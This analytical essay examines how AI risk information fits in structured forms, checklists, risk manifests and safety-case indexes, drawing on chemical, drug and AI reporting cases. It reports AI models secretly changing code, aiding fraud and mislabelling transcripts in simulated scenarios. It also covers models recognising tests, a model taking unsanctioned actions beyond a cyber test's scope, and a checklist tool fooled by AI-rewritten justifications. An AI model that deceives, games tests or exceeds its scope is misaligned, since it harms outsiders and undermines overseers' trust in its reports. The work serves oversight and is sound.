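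An experiment could test whether box-ticking comes from forms or from weak checking. Researchers would randomly assign developers to report on a model in prose or in a form, and tell half of each group that an expert would compare the report with the original test records. Assessors with access to those records would score every report for omissions and errors. If forms are the cause, the form reports should be worse whether or not developers expect a check. If weak checking is the cause, expecting a check should improve both formats by a similar amount. Forms might also do better than prose when developers expect a check and worse when they don't, because a number is easier to verify than a paragraph but also easier to enter without thinking.

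### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checks against a second source | Yes, for finding errors | Finds faults that reviewers miss; the effect on later reports is unclear |
| Checks by experts | Yes, in journals | Better reporting, but slow and expensive |
| Required reasons for blanks | Tried, without a comparison group | Many reasons are brief or missing |
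| Named signatory with liability | Only indirect evidence | Penalties get overdue documents filed, but may encourage over-warning |
| Feedback from readers | Hardly | Surveys of readers, with no test of whether reports improved |

#### Second sources and experts

The simplest checks compare a claim with something its author didn't write. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a Canadian startup, examined more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and said it found invented citations in at least 53. Three or more reviewers had read each of those papers without catching the invented citations. Software can also look for contradictions within a document. *Beyond fabrication* describes statcheck, a tool that recalculated roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But this kind of check can't detect invented data if the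 author's arithmetic is right.

Language models can compare a checklist with the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes offering authors such a tool before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. Authors submitted 234 papers to it, and in more than 70 per cent of the 78 survey responses afterwards, they said they would revise their paper or checklist. Of the 52 respondents who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy. Participants were volunteers and there was no control group, so the study can't show that the papers improved.

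More worryingly, Goldberg and colleagues could make the tool more lenient by having an AI rewrite the justifications, including by adding made-up claims, without changing the paper. The tool used GPT-4, and current models would probably be harder to fool. But a better model can't establish from the paper alone that an experiment took place. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) likewise points out that someone who had fabricated results could complete a checklist as easily as anyone else.

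A stronger check is to run the experiment again. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), authors state which command in their code should reproduce each table and how much the numbers may vary. An AI agent then runs the code where it can and compares the output with the paper, so an author's "yes" can be proved wrong. For AI safety documents, the nearest equivalent would be to rerun a reported test or inspect its logs, though this is an inference. Outsiders rarely have the access they would need to do either.

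Experts can judge what software can't, such as whether a reason makes sense. Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review significantly improved them. The main obstacle to expert review is cost, as with ECHA's compliance checks. Sampling makes such checks affordable for a regulator, and it could deter box-ticking because companies don't know whose report will be checked. That deterrent probably depends on penalties, since the usual mistakes in safety data sheets have persisted through years of sampling with few fines.

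#### Reasons, liability and readers

When asked to give a reason for every blank, EMNLP authors often wrote a few words or nothing. Jinnath and Zhao propose rejecting empty explanations and setting a minimum word count. A minimum would be easy to enforce, but it would also reward padding. They also suggest disabling follow-up questions after a "no". That would prevent contradictions without making any answer more accurate, and it would remove a useful sign of carelessness. ECHA's staff took a better approach by rejecting reasons that gave them nothing specific to verify, though nobody has measured how many of the revised reasons were true.

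The evidence on liability is indirect. Formal FDA notices got overdue trial results posted, but liability for omissions probably made drug labels longer. A penalty for false statements might work better, but California's, which applies to AI developers, is too new to judge. None of these cases tests whether a report becomes more accurate when a named person has to sign it.

There is even less evidence on feedback from readers. In 2019, 34 per cent of NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a paper. At two of the conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied, 77 per cent of reviewers found them at least somewhat useful. The figures aren't comparable, because NeurIPS reviewers could also answer that they hadn't read the checklist. Neither survey tested whether telling authors which answers reviewers found useful would improve later answers.

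Readers can also avoid penalizing honest answers. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection and that authors should generally get credit for being open about limitations. This ought to reduce the temptation to tick "yes". But the same guidelines let reviewers decide whether to use the checklist, so they may never check a false "yes".

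## Which AI risk information fits in fields and which does not

Even a correct entry can mislead readers, as the pregnancy risk letters did, and better checks can't fix that. Comparing the entries that worked with those that didn't suggests five tests for whether a value suits a field. These tests are inferred from the chemical, drug and AI cases, not taken from a published standard.

- **A stable object.** The thing described stays the same after someone fills in the form. The polyethylene slurry failed this test because it was safe when wet and explosive once it dried.
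- **An agreed way of measuring it.** Two competent people would get roughly the same answer. FDA's working group could not design levels of pregnancy risk that met this standard.
- **A meaning that survives a change of context.** Someone who finds the entry in a database, without the surrounding text, still understands it correctly.
- **A cheap check.** Software or a non-specialist can compare the entry with something else. A REACH waiver based on low solubility passes, but an argument that two solvents affect the liver in the same way does not.
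- **A known reader.** The designer can name someone who will use the entry. ONC had no public evidence that anyone had opened the 31 items it required.

A value can mislead even if the developer is honest when the thing it describes keeps changing, there is no agreed method for determining it, or its meaning depends on context. If all that's missing is an easy way to check the value, an honest entry is still correct, but readers can't tell it from a dishonest one. An entry that nobody reads doesn't mislead anyone, but the work of filling it in is wasted.

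### A flash point and a tendency to deceive

A flash point fits in a field because a supplier can give the number and name the standard method used to measure it in a few words. The method matters because it affects the reading. In a closed-cup test, a technician slowly warms a sample in a small covered cup and brings a flame to the vapour at set intervals until it ignites. An open cup usually gives a higher reading because some of the vapour escapes. Developers have no standard method to name for measuring a model's tendency to deceive people.

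| Test | A solvent's flash point | A model's tendency to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Stable object | Same mixture, same flash point | Varies with the model's instructions, tools and later training |
| Agreed method | Standard laboratory methods | Different scenarios and definitions |
| Meaning survives context | 17 °C means the same in a warehouse and a hospital | A rate from staged scenarios may not apply in a customer's office |
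| Cheap check | Another laboratory can repeat the test | Evaluators need access, and the model may recognise the test |
| Known reader | Warehouse managers and fire crews | Regulators and buyers, who face different decisions |

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used leading models as agents in simulated high-stakes work. In some cases the models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These cases show that models can deceive people in some situations, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because the scenarios were not a sample of ordinary work.

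Even classifying a known incident takes judgement. In its June progress report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates incidents on separate scales for deceptiveness and for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended (METR, 2026). Evaluators therefore have to decide what the agent knew, and they could reasonably disagree.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed most with the company about how sensitive its alignment tests were, partly because the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. A low deception score could therefore mean that a model is honest, that it recognised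 the test, or that it was trained to do well on it.

### Facts, measurements and judgements

Applying the five tests to the contents of AI safety documents produces three groups.

| Group | Examples | What belongs in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Version, licence, release date, contact address, incident number | The value |
| Measurements | Test scores, refusal rates, capability thresholds | The value and the conditions that produced it |
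| Judgements | Whether safeguards are sufficient, whether a model is misaligned, what nobody tested | A link to the argument |

Facts usually pass all five tests, and a reader can often settle a dispute about a fact by checking a single document. Facts still need clear rules, because if a company changes the filters around a model but keeps the model's name, two records with the same version number could describe products that behave differently.

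A measurement is hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was made. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests last year and 90 per cent this year. The model may have become less careful, or the developer may have replaced blunt requests with disguised ones or started counting partial answers as failures to refuse. Unless the developer also reports which requests it used and how it scored the answers, a buyer can't tell whether the change is good, bad or neither.

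Capability thresholds are even harder to fit in fields, because the threshold can change as well as the model. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic updated its threshold for models that automate AI research. A "no" in a field called "threshold crossed" could therefore have meant different things before and after the update. The answer can also be disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgment that a yes/no field can't record.

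#### Why judgements don't fit

Two equally informed experts can disagree about whether a risk is relevant to a particular product, because the answer depends partly on which harms they care about. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a system built at IBM that takes a description of an AI application and a type of risk, searches the web for evidence, and produces a "supporting" or "contradicting" verdict for a risk card. The system is meant to organise the evidence and leave the judgement to people.

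Even so, the verdict can be misleading. The system breaks each claim into smaller ones and can label these as supported, contradicted or undecided, but only support counts in favour of the risk in the overall verdict. A lack of evidence can therefore produce the same "contradicting" entry as evidence that the risk is absent. Allowing "undecided" as a third overall verdict would fix this particular problem.

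That would not fix a second problem, which is that the system can judge a model using evidence about other models. Tirupathi and colleagues tested the system on a model that forecasts house prices, based on a real case in which the property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after inaccurate predictions. The system found research on highly accurate price models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. The research may have been sound, but it was not about the model being assessed. A reader would have to see the evidence behind the conclusion to notice this.

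Information about what nobody tested is partly fact and partly judgement. A form can list well-known tests and let a developer mark each one "not run" with a reason, much as REACH does with waivers. But it can't list dangers that nobody has thought of. One of the main claims in Anthropic's risk report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the right dangers. If that claim were wrong, no blank field elsewhere on a form would reveal it.

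### A test result as a record

A real result shows how much information a measurement needs. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. In some runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This record uses details from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), with the uncertainty calculated from the counts.

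| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test version | Flag challenge in a simulated network, in AISI's earlier set-up |
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards used in general releases |
| Tools | Internet access |
| Attempts | 43 runs |
| Prompting effort | A request to retrieve the flag |
| Score | Unsanctioned actions in 9 runs (21%) |
| Uncertainty | About 11% to 35% |

A full record would also include the exact instructions, an identifier for the challenge and any limit on running time. The uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval that assumes the runs were independent. It covers only chance, not possible mistakes by evaluators about which actions were unsanctioned, so the record should link to the definition they used and, where possible, to the transcripts.

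Now suppose AISI gives a new model the same challenge without internet access and finds no unsanctioned actions that affect outsiders. The new model could not have reached an outsider unless it broke out of the simulated network, and the old model might also have scored zero under those conditions. Someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the rate had fallen from 21 per cent to zero and that the new model was much safer. This mistake is realistic because internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

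The way evaluators count attempts can make just as much difference. If each run has a 21 per cent chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one in ten runs is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.79¹⁰). If one developer reported the rate per run and another reported the share of ten-run batches with any incident, the first model would look more than four times as safe even if the two behaved identically.

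#### Scores that set no upper limit

Prompting effort matters most when evaluators want to know the limits of a model's abilities. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. A score from such a test shows that the model can do at least this much, but it might do more with better instructions or more attempts.

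A record of a capability test should have a field for whether the score is a lower limit, a best estimate or an upper limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on other evidence, including trends in earlier models and some information from Anthropic, so the 38 results alone would not explain it.

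#### Reporting standards

Standards for reporting evaluations increasingly call for this kind of context. STREAM, published in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers describe what they tested, how they ran the test and how the results affected their conclusions. It includes a short template, but many of the answers are explanations rather than single values.

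*Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for energy use. Developers would have to report the energy a model consumes in operation under a standard set-up that specifies the task, hardware and measurement method. They would also have to disclose how heavily they used the hardware, so that readers could adjust for differences between machines.

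Energy suits this approach because engineers agree on what a kilowatt-hour is. The same rule would make deception scores easier to interpret, but not necessarily comparable, because two developers could disclose every condition and still have tested different things. Software should not rank two scores when an important condition differs, or should at least display the difference next to them. This recommendation is also an inference, but it would prevent the mistake in the internet example.

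### What a rating of "low" leaves out

Anthropic's risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists. One of the report's conclusions, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, would fit in a field as one word.

METR's assessment would fit in the same field. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as METR's best guess. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

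How long a risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. Suppose two companies both report low risk. One has a weak model with poor safeguards, and the other has a powerful model with safeguards that outsiders have tested thoroughly. If each releases a more capable model, the main reason for the first company's rating no longer applies. The second company's rating might still hold, but someone would have to check that the safeguards work on the new model. A buyer who saw only "low" for both companies would not know which rating was less likely to hold.

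The reviewers' access also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was checking it. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same rating but trusted the monitoring too much.

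The rating also covers only catastrophic harm from misalignment, for models as of July 15, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyber risk is outside the report's core threat models. A company that bought a model because its "risk" field read "low" might wrongly assume that the rating covered attacks on computer networks.

#### Four ratings and four kinds of review

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings, and its responses show how much two similar entries can differ. Besides the two reviews of the August 2026 report, the table includes METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition.

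| Anthropic's report | Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because capabilities were limited |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | The report did not adequately support the rating |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because capabilities were limited |
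| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but the models might have crossed the early warning threshold |

A field for outside review with the options "agreed" and "disagreed" would group three of these responses together, although the reviewers had different reservations. Neither option would clearly fit the February response, because a reviewer can criticise the support for a conclusion without believing that the conclusion is false.

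More fields would help with part of this. They could record facts such as the coverage date, the models covered, the reviewer's name and the documents the reviewer saw. A developer could also select its main reason for a rating from a short list, such as limited capability, alignment or safeguards. This would at least distinguish the two imaginary companies. But most ratings rest on a combination of reasons, and the list would not show how strongly each one supports the rating.

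### Two proposals for structured risk documents

Wasi and colleagues propose going beyond separate measurements with an AI risk manifest, a machine-readable file that would accompany a model as a software bill of materials accompanies a program. It would identify the model, describe its intended use, data, performance, limitations, fairness, energy use and security, and link to the laws that apply.

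Wasi and colleagues' best argument is that a shared format would reduce duplication. A developer that sells the same product in Europe, China and the United States may now have to describe it three times. With a shared format, each regulator could apply its own legal limits to the same evidence, so the countries would have to agree on how to report risk but not on how much is acceptable. Wasi and colleagues expect this to help small companies most, because they have the fewest people to handle paperwork.

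This short extract from their example describes an imaginary system that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first:

```
"bias_metrics": {
 "equalized_odds_score": 0.92,
 "disparate_impact_ratio": 0.87
}
"limitations": [
 "not validated for pediatric patients"
]
"eu_ai_act_risk_tier": "high_risk"
```

The limitation is clear to almost any hospital buyer, but the ratio of 0.87 is harder to interpret. A disparate impact ratio usually divides the rate at which one group gets a favourable result by the rate for another group. Here it could mean that the system marks 87 per cent of one group and 100 per cent of the other as urgent, or 8.7 per cent and 10 per cent. A ratio below 1 also does not prove unfairness, because urgent cases may actually be less common in one group.

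Wasi and colleagues require developers to put the number in context by reporting definitions, subgroups and known limitations. They also let developers choose their metrics, as long as they explain the choice. This is sensible because fairness has no single correct definition, but it leaves hospitals with figures they may not be able to compare, as ONC's performance items did.

Whether a risk tier fits in a field depends on what the manifest describes. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's tier depends largely on its use, so a model that is part of a high-risk triage system might be in a lower tier when it sorts a clinic's stationery orders. A tier entry works in a manifest for the triage system, but it would be misleading if a software company copied it along with the model into a different product.

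The proposal is strongest on how entries would be checked. Wasi and colleagues recognise that a digital signature can't make an entry true, so they propose that independent auditors rerun evaluations on the same data, and that a certificate be withdrawn if a product's performance in use no longer matches its certified values. This is sound for fairness and energy scores, but a rerun of a test for deception could reproduce the score exactly and still miss what the original test missed, because the model might recognise the test both times.

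#### AI Cards

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes a particular use of an AI system rather than the model alone. Its example is software that watches students during exams. Each card has a summary for people and a more detailed specification that software can read, both based on the paper's analysis of what the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

This design handles changes of context better than a label for a general-purpose model, because the card specifies the setting. There are also good reasons for the machine-readable version. Several companies may supply the data, model and final product, and someone who updates one document can easily forget another. Linked data would let auditors search across the documents, help buyers compare systems and make the card easier to update when the law changes. The summary could give outsiders an overview without revealing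 confidential details.

The risks themselves are harder to put in fields. Golpayegani and colleagues include each risk's likelihood, severity, source and consequences in the information they identify for risk management. Suppose an exam system might accuse a student of cheating because she looks away from the screen when she thinks. The source and consequence are easy to describe, but one supplier might call the likelihood "medium" if this happened in one exam in 20, while another might use the same word for one in 2,000. The two entries can match but mean different things unless the vocabulary defines the levels and the suppliers have measured the rate.

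Golpayegani and colleagues also recognise that some risks depend on details that may appear only after a customer starts using the system. The card would then need updating, but they note that the law does not make clear which changes are large enough to require an update. An auditor can use a link between the card and the product to see that something has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

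Both proposals therefore work best for identity, data sources, intended use and links between documents. They are useful for measurements if developers include the conditions they were made under. They also give developers a place to record judgements, but not a way to establish that those judgements are right.

### Using fields to index an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe inside the company", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence a reader can examine. The argument needs prose because a reader has to understand why the evidence supports the claim and what could make the argument fail.

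Fields can still help people find their way through it. The misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report already has eight numbered claims, several with numbered subclaims, and a list of limitations. The following table turns one subclaim into an index entry. The last row is invented, and the others summarise the report or METR's review.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim number | 3.1 |
| Claim | Experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely |
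| Models | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" |
| Coverage date | July 15, 2026 |
| Supports | Claim 3 |
| Depends on | Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Stated limitation | Covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes |
| Outside review | METR, October 2026, based on the internal report |
| Reopen if | A model turns out to have concealed misaligned behaviour |

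The "depends on" field is the most useful one because software could use it to list every claim affected by a new finding in seconds, while a reader of a 186-page PDF would have to trace the connections by hand. For example, if earlier models could hide what they were doing, it is much less reassuring that nobody saw them misbehave, so a new discovery about covert behaviour should lead Anthropic to reconsider Claim 3.1 as well as Claim 1.

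A similar index could have helped with another part of the same report. Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program meant to catch dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it retroactively revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. The company could have used an index to search for every claim that relied on the classifier, although the index would not have found the gap.

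Software could also run simple factual checks, such as flagging a claim with no evidence, a test that predates the model it supposedly covers, or two claims that rely only on each other. An expert would still have to read the passages to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

#### Objections to the mixed design

A developer could fill in the links as carelessly as any other field. A link checker would have accepted the EMNLP answers that cited irrelevant sections. A neat index could also make a weak argument look more rigorous. Reviewers could reduce this problem by checking whether the sources behind a few randomly chosen links support the claims, which takes less time than assessing the whole case.

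Cotra, who helps conduct METR's investigations, raises the more basic objection that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too general and imprecise to verify. She thinks outside investigators should spend less effort proving or disproving claims in a safety case and more on proposing explanations, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

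She is right that a safety case can direct attention to the company's claims and away from questions the company did not ask. An investigator who followed Anthropic's index would start with eight claims chosen by Anthropic. But the two approaches are compatible if outsiders can add their own evidence and objections. The index would then need an entry for objections that don't match any existing claim, since these may be the most important.

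Confidentiality is harder to overcome. METR had extensive access to private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not fully check how it had reached them.

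METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. An index could do the same for every claim, with one field for whether the evidence is public, available to an outside reviewer, or restricted to the company. The restricted evidence would stay secret, but readers could see which steps of the argument they had to take on trust and whose word they were relying on.
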